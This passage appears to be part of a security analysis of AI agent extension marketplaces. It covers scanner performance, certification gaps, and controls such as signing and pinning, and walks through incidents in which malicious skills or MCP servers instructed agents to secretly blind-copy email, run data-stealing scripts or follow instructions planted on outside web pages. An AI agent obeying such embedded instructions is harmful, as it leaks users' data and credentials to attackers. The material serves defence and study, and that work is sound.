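Some of the largest percentages in circulation measure security issues rather than malware. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that 534 of its 3,984 skills, or 13.4%, had at least one critical security issue, which is seven times the number of malicious payloads Snyk confirmed. A skill's author can create a critical flaw by accident, for example by leaving a password in a script. The user may still lose data, but only if someone else exploits the mistake.

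"Suspicious" is another broad category. ESET called about 25,000 skills suspicious, eight times as many as it called malicious. ClawHub rated 37.8% of its skills suspicious in May, meaning users should review them before trusting them. One was a remote control for Roku televisions from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through channels that weren't clearly disclosed.

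Even calling a skill malicious can be a policy judgement. One of ClawHub's 206 malicious skills was a browser tool that openly advertised that it could get past websites' bot checks. Koc and colleagues compare it to potentially unwanted programs, because the person who installs it isn't necessarily the victim.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declared with what they could actually do. It considers undisclosed capabilities dangerous, but says that permissions a skill declares and never uses are almost always left over from a template. Either mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove the author's intent.

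A skill can also be risky because of the access it needs to work. ESET describes one that rates videos with Google's Gemini model and therefore has to read the user's Gemini key, which is the same access a thief would need.

### Do the scanners agree?

Koc and colleagues compared how the three scanners that ClawHub used in May 2026 (VirusTotal, a static analysis and SkillSpector) classified all 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half, but all three flagged only 468. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

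| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Share of skills either flagged | Highest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |

(The last column shows what the overlap would be if the scanner with more flags had flagged everything the other did.)

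The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and the static analysis exaggerates their disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analysis only 4,434, so the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analysis did, but it also flagged almost half of all skills, so it would have flagged about half of those by chance. VirusTotal and the static analysis disagree much more clearly, since they flagged similar numbers of skills but few of the same ones.

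Disagreement among the three scanners doesn't prove that one of them made a mistake, because they don't all check for the same things. VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware, while SkillSpector assesses instructions and capabilities. If a skill contains no malware but gives the agent far more access than it needs, a clean result from VirusTotal and a warning from SkillSpector can both be correct.

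Agreement between the scanners wouldn't prove that they were accurate either, because they could all miss the same new attack. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which skills really are malicious, but the ClawHub dataset has only ClawScan's automated verdicts, which already take the three scanners' results into account. The comparison does show that a marketplace using only VirusTotal or only the static analysis would miss about 90% of the skills that at least one of the other two scanners flagged, while one using only SkillSpector would miss about 30%.

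VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. Koc and colleagues report that the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so SkillSpector flagged every one of these skills for which it had a result. Little can therefore be inferred from its low count about how well it recognises malware, although Koc and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the two scanners detect different dangers.

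### How much do scanners catch?

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills include the 703 real cases, 27 samples from existing scanners' test suites, and 3,214 skills that a language model generated by adding known kinds of attack to harmless skills. The researchers had an agent use each generated skill in a sandbox and kept those that triggered the intended behaviour. For attacks through written instructions, they also kept skills whose attack the agent recognised and refused. The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

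The table shows five of the twelve configurations they tested.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Real cases caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

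(The paper gives false alarms as numbers of skills. Sentry's figure for real cases is a minimum worked out from the paper's results for different types of attack.)

Snyk and VirusTotal rarely flag a harmless skill, but they miss most of the malicious ones in the full benchmark. The scanners that use language models catch far more malicious skills but also raise many more false alarms.

VirusTotal does much better on the real cases because 609 of the 703 deliver conventional malware, usually as a fake prerequisite. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials. The researchers also found the real cases by starting from public reports, so antivirus companies may already have learned to recognise them. VirusTotal's false alarm rate may be artificially low too, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which probably included VirusTotal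 at the time.

False alarms matter a lot when malware is rare. Suppose 300 of the 90,000 skills in a marketplace are malicious, which is ESET's rate of about one in 300. At the benchmark's rates, Sentry's scanner would catch 295 of them but also flag about 21,000 harmless skills, so only one alarm in 72 would be correct. VirusTotal would raise about 155 alarms, of which 65 would be correct, and miss the other 235 malicious skills. The marketplace would have to choose between reviewing thousands of harmless skills and letting most of the malware through. The false alarm rate could differ in practice because the benchmark's harmless skills were all popular.

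A small test by the firm Workloft illustrates the work of reviewing a scanner's warnings. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It raised 276 serious warnings. They read them all and found no malware, and 269 were false alarms. But the scanner did block nine of the ten malicious skills they planted.

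In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how well static analysis detects malicious skills without a language model. They wrote 266 malicious skills, mostly by inserting attacks into real ones, and mixed them with 2,000 harmless skills. Their scanner caught about 62% of the attacks. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged between about 1% and 5% of the harmless skills, depending on the test. It found 93% of the skills that sent data to an outsider, but only 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent with written instructions.

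The researchers then ran the scanner on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. They inspected the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, so the 1.75% shouldn't be read as a malware rate.

A malicious skill can also pass several scans. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a campaign that has been copying popular skills since July 2026. One malicious copy was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

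### Why are written instructions harder to judge than code?

Some code, such as a known password stealer, is harmful in almost any setting, and a scanner can recognise it without knowing what the user wants. Whether a sentence is harmful usually depends on the situation. Suppose Mira's SKILL.md tells Tomas's agent to send a copy of every invoice to an email address. This is useful if the address belongs to Tomas's accountant and he asked for the copies, but it is theft if the address belongs to Mira and Tomas doesn't know about it. A scanner that reads only the skill may not be able to tell whose address it is or what Tomas agreed to.

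Real malicious skills work in similar ways. Liu and colleagues found an email skill with instructions to blind-copy messages to the attacker and not to tell the user. The instruction to keep this secret makes the skill fairly easy to recognise as malicious. Another skill was a copy of a legitimate presentation tool with three added lines telling the agent to run a backup script. Many legitimate skills contain such an instruction, but this script uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. A reviewer has to read the script as well as the instruction, and consider whether a presentation tool needs it.

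On ClawHub, SkillSpector's warnings about possible data theft did little to separate the skills that ClawScan rated clean from those it rated suspicious. They appeared in 2.9% of the clean skills and 3.9% of the suspicious ones. Many legitimate skills also send data elsewhere, such as one that posts summaries of a user's email to a chat channel. Warnings about dangerous code separated the two groups much better, appearing in 0.7% of the clean skills and 5.2% of the suspicious ones. However, ClawScan takes SkillSpector's warnings into account, so its verdicts aren't an independent test of them.

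Some of Workloft's false alarms came from skills that quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent not to obey it.

Scanners that use language models can consider this context, but not always well. In MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks carried out by code and 74.8% of those that relied on written instructions. Cisco's scanner caught 96.5% and 83.1%. Both did worst on skills that slipped false or biased content into the agent's answers, catching about a third of them. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to answer, so a scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the skill's stated purpose. Sentry's weakness was false alarms. Its scanner caught 97.6% of the attacks that relied on instructions, although the paper's abstract says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them.

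Running a skill is less likely to confirm an attack when the attack is in the skill's text instead of its code. Malicious code usually leaves traces, such as a network connection or a changed file, but a malicious instruction does nothing until an agent follows it, and the agent may refuse. In the sandbox, Guo and colleagues could confirm 94.5% of the code attacks they had generated, but only 75.8% of the instruction attacks. For the instruction attacks, they mostly had to rely on a language model's opinion of whether the agent's answer had changed as the attacker intended.

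A reviewer may not see all of a skill's text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions can reveal new kinds of attack, but they can't show how common those attacks are in marketplaces, because they aren't a random sample.

Code isn't always easier to judge. The scanner in SkillsMetric missed all 11 skills that destroyed a user's files, because they used the same commands as ordinary clean-up scripts.

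It is hard to say how many attacks rely only on plain-language instructions. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the flaws in their malicious skills in the SKILL.md files, but that figure doesn't isolate such attacks, because a SKILL.md file can also contain commands that download and run a program. Instructions that manipulated the agent or made it leak data accounted for 33.1% of the flaws. Among the 703 real cases in MalSkillBench, only 12 mainly tried to change the agent's goals, role or rules. The true share may be higher, since scanners are more likely to miss such skills.

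## Does a review still hold when an extension can change afterwards?

ClawHub's scanners read the files that a publisher submits. But a skill may send the agent to a web page, and an MCP server may run entirely on its provider's computers. The owner of the page or server can change it after the review without publishing a new version, so no scan starts and no signature fails. The review holds only until the owner makes such a change. By contrast, the malicious updates to browser extensions arrived as new versions, which Google had a chance to examine.

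Mira's invoice skill could have this weakness in several ways. Its SKILL.md might tell the agent to look up the current tax rates on her website. She might move the addition to a remote MCP server, which sends Tomas's agent a description of its tools. Or a marketplace might list her repository by name and install whatever it contains that day.

| What changes after the review | Would a signature on the reviewed files fail? | Would a pin to the reviewed files help? |
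|---|---|---|
| The web page with the tax rates | No, the files are the same | No |
| The code on Mira's server | No, Tomas never receives it | No |
| The server's description of a tool | Only if Mira signs descriptions too and someone else made the change | Only if the agent also stores a hash of the description |
| The contents of the repository | Only if the agent expects Mira's key and the new owner doesn't have it | Yes, if the agent checks what it receives |

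### Voice assistants had the problem first

Amazon and Google faced the same difficulty years before MCP existed, with third-party add-ons for their voice assistants (Alexa "skills" and Google Assistant "actions"). The assistant's operator stores an add-on's name and the phrases it responds to, while the code that decides what to answer runs on a server the developer controls. Both companies certified add-ons before listing them, but their testers couldn't read that code, and developers could change it at any time without a new certification.

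In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) measured how many rule violations the certification caught. Between April 2019 and July 2020 they submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each designed to break one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some contained advertising or hate speech, and some asked children for their names.

| | Submitted | Certified | Share |
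|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 | 24% |

The 100% for Alexa includes resubmissions. Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on first submission, and the researchers reworked and resubmitted the other 41 until they passed. The 234 skills were also not independent tests, because the researchers submitted some repeatedly to see whether Amazon treated them consistently, which it often did not. Amazon twice rejected one skill containing hate speech, for different reasons, then certified it with the same content on the third attempt. In one day, it also approved twenty skills that the researchers had submitted from a single account within ten minutes, although each broke a different rule.

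Cheng and colleagues thus mostly measured what the first review missed. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested what a developer could do after that review. They published a trip planner skill that Amazon had certified, then changed its server code so that it asked users for their phone numbers. They collected no user data. Amazon required a new review if a developer changed a skill's settings or the phrases it understood, but not if they changed the server code. This one test shows that such a change was possible but doesn't measure how often developers made one.

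The same researchers collected the store pages of 90,194 different skills from seven countries. That survey couldn't measure later changes either, because a store page looks the same whatever the server does.

Amazon digitally signed the requests it sent to a developer's server, and during certification it checked that the server refused unsigned ones. The server could therefore verify that a request came from Amazon, but Amazon had no similar way to verify that the server still ran the code its testers had tried. Publisher names were also unreliable. Lentzsch and colleagues published test skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, and Amazon objected only when they tried Philips.

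*SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) used automated conversations to test 54,055 live Alexa skills and 5,583 live Google actions, and found that 6,079 of the skills (11%) and 175 of the actions (3%) broke at least one rule. This kind of test doesn't show whether a violation was present at certification or introduced later, so the 11% includes both.

### Would certifying every change have worked?

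*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) relays a proposal to certify a skill again whenever its developer changes either the part Amazon stores or the code on the server. The survey notes that this would slow certification. A bigger obstacle is that Amazon would have to find out about changes on computers it didn't run. The survey therefore also recommends giving the assistant's operator access to the server code. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) describes certification as "a seemingly intractable problem" because of the architecture of voice platforms.

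The problem may have been easier to solve, because Amazon also offered to host developers' code. Cheng and colleagues used this service for 203 of their 234 skills. Amazon could in principle have examined the hosted code and held back changes until it approved them, but developers who wanted to keep their code secret or release changes quickly would have had reason to object.

Reviewing a whole catalogue again is disruptive too. In 2019 the security company SR Labs got both Amazon and Google to certify add-ons that could phish users and eavesdrop on them. According to *SR Labs Demonstrates Phishing and Eavesdropping Attacks on Amazon Echo* (2019), Google responded by reviewing its add-ons, and the review led to a widespread outage.

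Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added certification checks, and Google said it would keep improving its process. In the researchers' account, neither company promised to certify changes to server code.

### Remote MCP servers repeat the design

A remote MCP server is split the same way as an Alexa skill. The agent receives a list of tools with their descriptions, and the provider keeps the code. A marketplace that reviewed every changed description would have roughly the same rule as Amazon in 2020, which required a review for new phrases but not for new server code.

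Suppose Mira's server offers a tool with the description "adds up the invoices you send and returns the total", and a reviewer confirms that it does. Three things could happen later:

- Mira changes the description so that it also asks for customers' bank details. A stored hash of the old description would reveal the change.
- The description stays the same, but the server starts to keep a copy of every invoice. Neither Tomas nor the marketplace receives anything different.
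- The server adds an instruction for the agent to its answer. The agent does receive something different, but answers vary with every request anyway, so nobody can store a hash of the right one in advance.

The usual certificate for a secure web connection doesn't help with any of these, because it shows that the agent has reached Mira's web address but not which program is running there.

A harmful change can do more damage through an agent than through a voice assistant. Alexa sent a skill only the requests that matched its registered phrases, and never the raw audio. In the trip planner test, a user would have heard the question about the phone number and could have refused to answer. An agent may already know the number and send it without asking. It may also have access to files and accounts, and it acts on the answers it gets. Unlike a local server, a remote one doesn't run its code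 on the user's computer, so a dishonest provider is limited to what the agent sends and what it can persuade the agent to do.

### A clean skill with a link

A skill made only of text can have the same weakness if it tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page. In June 2026 AIR, a security company about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills, published an experiment with such a skill. It was presented as a way to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool, and it sent the agent to an outside site for the setup. The skill contained no malicious code. Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and those used by the skills.sh catalog all rated it safe, according to The Hacker News (2026).

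AIR also made the skill look reputable. It proposed adding the skill to a popular GitHub repository of 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Visitors to the repository saw around 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, although almost none of them can have been for AIR's skill. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

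Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. The skill's own files didn't have to change, so a signature on them would have stayed valid, a pin would have matched, and a provenance attestation would still have named the right repository.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the addresses its own script sent back, and nobody else has confirmed the total. AIR also had a commercial reason to publish a large number. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports the figure only as the company's claim.

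Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the experiment on GitHub and found the proposal, the maintainers' review and the skill itself, which was still available there three months after AIR's report. The Hacker News adds that other researchers have independently shown that the scanners miss content on outside pages, and that real attackers had been exploiting this gap for months.

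A careful reviewer could have caught this skill, because the outside address belonged to AIR and not to Google. Hoppe thinks anyone who didn't already know Stitch's real address had no chance of noticing, but a reviewer can look it up. A reviewer would have more trouble judging a link to a genuine site whose owner later changes the page or loses the domain, because nothing would be wrong on the day of the review.

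Marketplaces could forbid such links, but many skills use them. Firmis Labs, a security company that scanned 40,059 skills, found that 2,104 (5%) bring untrusted outside content into what the agent reads. Some of these presumably have no alternative. For example, a skill that reports current exchange rates has to fetch them from outside.

A narrower rule could allow outside data but not outside instructions. Anthropic already applies such a rule to connectors' tool descriptions. Its documentation also warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. But a language model reads data and instructions as the same kind of text, so an agent that fetches a page of exchange rates might also follow an instruction on that page.

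If the text rarely changes, the author can avoid the problem by including it in the extension. If Mira copied the tax rates into her skill, her signature would cover them, and a marketplace could scan each new version. But she would have to publish an update every time a rate changed, and Tomas would use the old rates until he installed it.

### Repositories that change hands

Registries such as skillsmp.com mostly link to skills on GitHub, so whoever controls a repository may be able to change what the next user installs. Control can pass to someone else when the owner sells the project, loses the account or abandons a name that a stranger then claims, as in npm's SlugFest flaw.

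AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports 925 exposed skills, all already in use, and 134,000 affected agents, from the company's earlier research on such takeovers. Both figures are AIR's own. An agent with an exposed skill hasn't necessarily run hostile code, so the 134,000 isn't a count of victims.

Researchers other than AIR have also demonstrated this weakness. They took over seven abandoned repositories that skill indexes still pointed to, which affected 121 skills. One had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

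Signing could help here if the agent stored the author's key, as Android does for app updates. A stranger who claimed Mira's abandoned repository name wouldn't have her key, so the agent could refuse the new files. Signing wouldn't protect Tomas if Mira sold the project and handed over her key. A pin would protect him in both cases, because his agent would keep installing the reviewed commit.

### A pin that four agents didn't check

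Until the summer of 2026, several agents didn't enforce such pins reliably. On 17 September AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, install plugins from marketplaces. When a marketplace had pinned a plugin to a commit, the agents requested that commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the pinned commit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is a single line that compares the commit received with the one requested.

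A hash, signature or attestation protects users only if the program that installs the extension checks it against what arrived. In the Axios attack, npm's public data showed that a malicious release lacked the usual provenance, but npm's installer didn't check for it.

The flaw also undermined the pins in Anthropic's community plugin marketplace. Before the fix, if a thief had changed Mira's repository after Anthropic's scan, Tomas's copy of Claude Code might have installed the thief's version despite the pin. AIR says a marketplace can't fully solve this, because the agent on the user's computer looks up the pinned version.

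An attacker could exploit the flaw only with control of the plugin's repository. But users need a pin precisely because an author may be dishonest, an account may be stolen or a repository may change hands. AIR describes millions of agents as vulnerable, but that figure can only refer to how many people use the four products, not how many of them had installed a plugin from a hostile repository.

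The evidence for the flaw is stronger than the evidence for AIR's counts of agents, because one vendor has publicly described a matching repair. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor had said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
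| Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | OpenAI's list of changes includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation promises that a pinned plugin won't change when its repository does |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it was retiring the product |

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June, so GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had about three months' notice before publication. GitHub's documentation describes what pinning in Copilot was supposed to do, and a user who relied on it would have had no reason to suspect that pinning worked differently. Google moved consumers from Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Anyone still using Gemini CLI has an agent that doesn't check its pins.

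According to reporting that Digital Matters cites, none of the four had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Digital Matters looked nine days later and found no advisory or CVE entry. Many organizations use such notices to decide which updates are urgent. The nine items in Anthropic's notes for the repaired version cover things like dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, so an administrator who read them would have had no reason to install the update quickly.

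## Which recorded attacks on agent extensions would signing have stopped?

Most known attacks on agent extensions would have gone ahead even if every agent had checked signatures properly. Of eight documented attacks and one experiment, mandatory signing would clearly have stopped only one, in which someone tampered with Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. In most of the others, the attackers published from their own accounts and could have signed the malware themselves.

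### postmark-mcp: harmful from one version to the next

postmark-mcp was an npm package that let an agent send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had copied the code and the name of Postmark's official MCP server. On 17 September 2025 he released version 1.0.16, which sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address, according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025).

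Koi, which discovered the attack, describes the publisher as a software engineer who used his real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that he first uploaded the package on 15 September, only two days before the harmful version. These dates don't support Koi's suggestion that users had trusted the tool for months. The download figures also fit the shorter history. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox, an email company, gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm.

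Koi acknowledges that its estimate of 300 affected organizations is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use. The total of 1,643 downloads is more reliable, but it may include harmless versions and copies that nobody ran.

OSV, a public malware database, added the package on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package without replying. Copies that people had already installed kept forwarding their email.

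Signing would not have stopped this attack, because the publisher would have signed version 1.0.16 like any other. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected users, but only those who installed the package in its first two days had a clean version to pin.

### The impostor Oura Ring server

Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote an MCP server that lets an agent read sleep and health data from the Oura Ring, a wearable sensor. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Straiker, describes a fake version that installed information-stealing malware. Straiker attributes the attack to SmartLoader, a criminal operation that previously spread malware through pirated software.

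The attackers prepared for months. They first copied Korbak's project to several GitHub accounts to make it look as if it had a community around it. Straiker counts at least five fake accounts. About a month later, another account published the harmful version, and the attackers got it listed on MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers.

Straiker published its findings on 5 February 2026, about two months after the harmful repository appeared. It says the attack exposed thousands of people but gives no number of downloads or victims. It is also unclear when the listings came down. CyberMaterial's *SmartLoader Uses Fake Oura Server* says malicious servers were still in public directories.

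Provenance could have helped here, because the source code in the repository matched Korbak's and the harmful file was only in the release archive. An untampered build from that source wouldn't have contained the file. The attackers would have had to put it in the public source or hide it in the build.

In *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain*, Stafford (2026) argues that Credence, an attestation system he is building, would have flagged the cloned server. Credence compares a package's stated author with the owner of its repository and checks whether the original author still appears among the contributors. The clone would have failed both checks. But honest copies of a project also have new owners, and Stafford made this assessment after Straiker had exposed the attack. He acknowledges that hashing the source code wouldn't have been enough, and that Credence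 wouldn't detect a server that someone compromised after it had passed.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organization with a similar name. The copies were harmless when they first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Six days later the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. Zenity noticed three weeks later, on 1 August. GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

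The skills had 1.7 million installs by then, but nobody knows how many people that represents. The figure combines installs of several skills, many of which referred to one another, and one user can be counted many times. Most of the installs probably came after the skills had turned malicious. On 5 July skills.sh showed 2,264 installs for one of them, and on 11 July its list of trending skills showed 46,600 for six. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security and that copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories.

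The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI that month. Outsiders recognised the first in under two hours and the second within one. The second package went through trusted publishing, even though its public source code was a harmless decoy that didn't match the published package. Signing therefore can't explain why detection was so much faster than on skills.sh. A likelier explanation is that more people scan new PyPI packages for malware. One of the reports came from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service.

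Checking the publisher's right to a name might not have helped either, because the attacker had registered a web domain that resembled Paperclip's name and could have passed a domain check like the MCP Registry's.

### Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's marketplace serves extensions from a store of copies saved from Open VSX. On 29 October 2026 an attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that store. The originals on Open VSX stayed clean, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. The malware appeared to Cursor's users under the genuine listing, so the attacker didn't need to impersonate Anthropic or break into its account.

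The break-in began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI company it shared data with. The attacker used the key to copy records of old coding sessions. Some of these records still contained credentials, which gave access to some of Cursor's internal tools.

Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the malicious extension was available from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor removed the extension as soon as the company noticed it, so detection took about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it. The extension tried to set up a backdoor for remote login, but this mostly failed because the attacker made programming errors and the extension normally lacked administrator rights. It still sent details about the user's computer to the attacker and left files that remained after users uninstalled it.

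A signature from Anthropic would have stopped this attack if Cursor's editor had checked it against a key stored out of the attacker's reach. Cursor could also have signed the copies itself, since the attacker never obtained the keys it uses to sign its own app. A pin would have needed to include a hash, because the malicious copies carried the version numbers 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and a user who had pinned only one of those numbers could have received a malicious copy.

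### What would each control have done?

The answer depends on how strictly the agent applies each control. The table assumes the following:

- **Signature:** the agent rejects any file that doesn't match the key registered for its listing, but anyone can register a key for a new listing.
- **Verified identity:** somebody has checked the publisher's legal name, as a certificate authority would, and the marketplace displays it.
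- **Provenance attestation:** the record has to be valid and name the repository registered for the listing.
- **Pin:** the user has stored the hash of a version from before the attack.

"Slowed" means that the attack would have cost more or reached fewer people.

| Incident | Mandatory signature | Verified identity | Provenance attestation | Pinned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Not affected: the publisher would have signed it | Not affected: he already used his real name | Slowed: the record would not name Postmark's repository | Slowed: clean versions existed for two days |
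| 85 skills posing as known brands, found in January 2026 | Not affected: the attacker would have signed them | Slowed: the name would not match the brand | Not affected: it would name the attacker's repository | Not affected: no clean version known |
| ClawHavoc on ClawHub, early 2026 | Not affected: the attackers would have signed the skills | Slowed: each account would cost more | Not affected: it would name the attackers' repositories | Not affected: no clean version known |
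| Oura Ring impostor, February 2026 | Not affected: the attackers would have signed it | Slowed: the name would not be Korbak's | Slowed: the archive did not match its source | Not affected: no clean version known |
| AIR's test skill, June 2026 (an experiment) | Not affected: only an outside page changed | Not affected: AIR is a real company | Not affected: the repository was the right one | Not affected: the skill's files stayed the same |
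| Cloned Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Not affected: the attacker would have signed them | Slowed: the attacker would need a false name | Not affected: users could already see the repository's name | Slowed: protects only those who installed before 11 July |
| Copied skills with a Windows password stealer, from July 2026 | Not affected: the attackers would have signed them | Slowed: each account would cost more | Not affected: it would name the attackers' repositories | Not affected: no clean version known |
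| dforge-mcp, September 2026 | Stopped only if the maintainer kept the signing key off GitHub | Not affected: the account was genuine | Not affected: the attestation was valid | Slowed: protects existing users |
| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Stopped: the attacker did not have Anthropic's key | Not affected: the listing was genuine | Stopped: Anthropic's build had not produced the files | Slowed: protects those with a genuine hash |

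(The verdicts are the author's own judgements, not findings of the sources.)

Signing would have stopped one of the nine attacks in the table, but that fraction is not an estimate of how often signing would work. The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and the attackers had little reason to steal signing keys because the marketplaces didn't require signatures. If marketplaces required them, some attackers would try to steal the keys, as they have on Windows.

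Verified identity would have slowed five of the incidents but stopped none, because users would still have had to notice that the name was wrong. Attestations can be more useful when an impostor lies about where the code comes from. Pluto Security (2026) describes a campaign on Open VSX in which publishers uploaded copies of real extensions, some with names related to Claude or Gemini, and claimed that they came from the original projects' repositories. The publishers' accounts had no connection with those projects, so a mandatory attestation would have exposed the false claim automatically.

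### How much could identity checks have achieved on ClawHub?

Identity checks look most promising against ClawHavoc, because a few people uploaded so many skills. Koi's first audit linked 335 of ClawHub's 341 malicious skills to this campaign. Without them, the malicious share would have fallen from 11.9% to:

(341 − 335) / (2,857 − 335) = 6 / 2,522 = 0.24%

OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* reports 386 skills that all used the same control server, which supports the idea of a single campaign. Three of the six skills that Koi lists separately also contacted that server, so the campaign may have been slightly larger.

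| What identity checks keep out | Malicious skills left | All skills left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| The 335 skills | 6 | 2,522 | 0.24% |
| Also the three that used the same server | 3 | 2,519 | 0.12% |
| The 335 skills and half of the harmless ones | 6 | 1,264 | 0.47% |

The 0.24% is a best case because it assumes the check would have stopped the ClawHavoc campaign completely. The check might also have deterred some of the other six, but that would hardly change the result. It matters much more whether ClawHavoc's operators would have bought a false identity.

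Prices on Windows suggest that the attackers behind ClawHavoc could have afforded a false signing identity. Black Basta paid about $4,000 for a certificate, and Fox Tempest charged $5,000 to $9,000 for its signing plans, although Malpedia's *Fox Tempest* notes that the more expensive plans included ready-made virtual machines. Microsoft contrasts this with RedVDS, a criminal service that cost as little as $24 a month, and concludes that more sophisticated groups will pay thousands for a better chance of success. AMOS, the stealer that ClawHavoc spread on Macs, rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. A false identity would therefore cost the same as renting AMOS for four to eighteen months, which could well deter a beginner.

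A large campaign can spread the cost of signing identities over many skills. Antiy traced 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history to 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067 of them. Two identities at $4,000 each would have added about $7.50 per package for those two accounts. The campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. Victims of the Trust Wallet attack lost about $3,400 each on average, and stealing that much from three people would have covered both identities. ClawHavoc's victims may have had much less to steal, and nobody has published what the campaign earned.

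If the operators had paid, the malicious share would still have been 11.9% despite the identity check, at least until someone reported the skills. The check would have been much more expensive to defeat if ClawHub had also limited how many skills each publisher could upload. Under the Chrome Web Store's new default of two extensions per publisher, 335 skills would have needed 168 identities, which would cost $672,000 at Black Basta's price. The attackers would presumably have uploaded far fewer skills.

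### The case for mandatory signing

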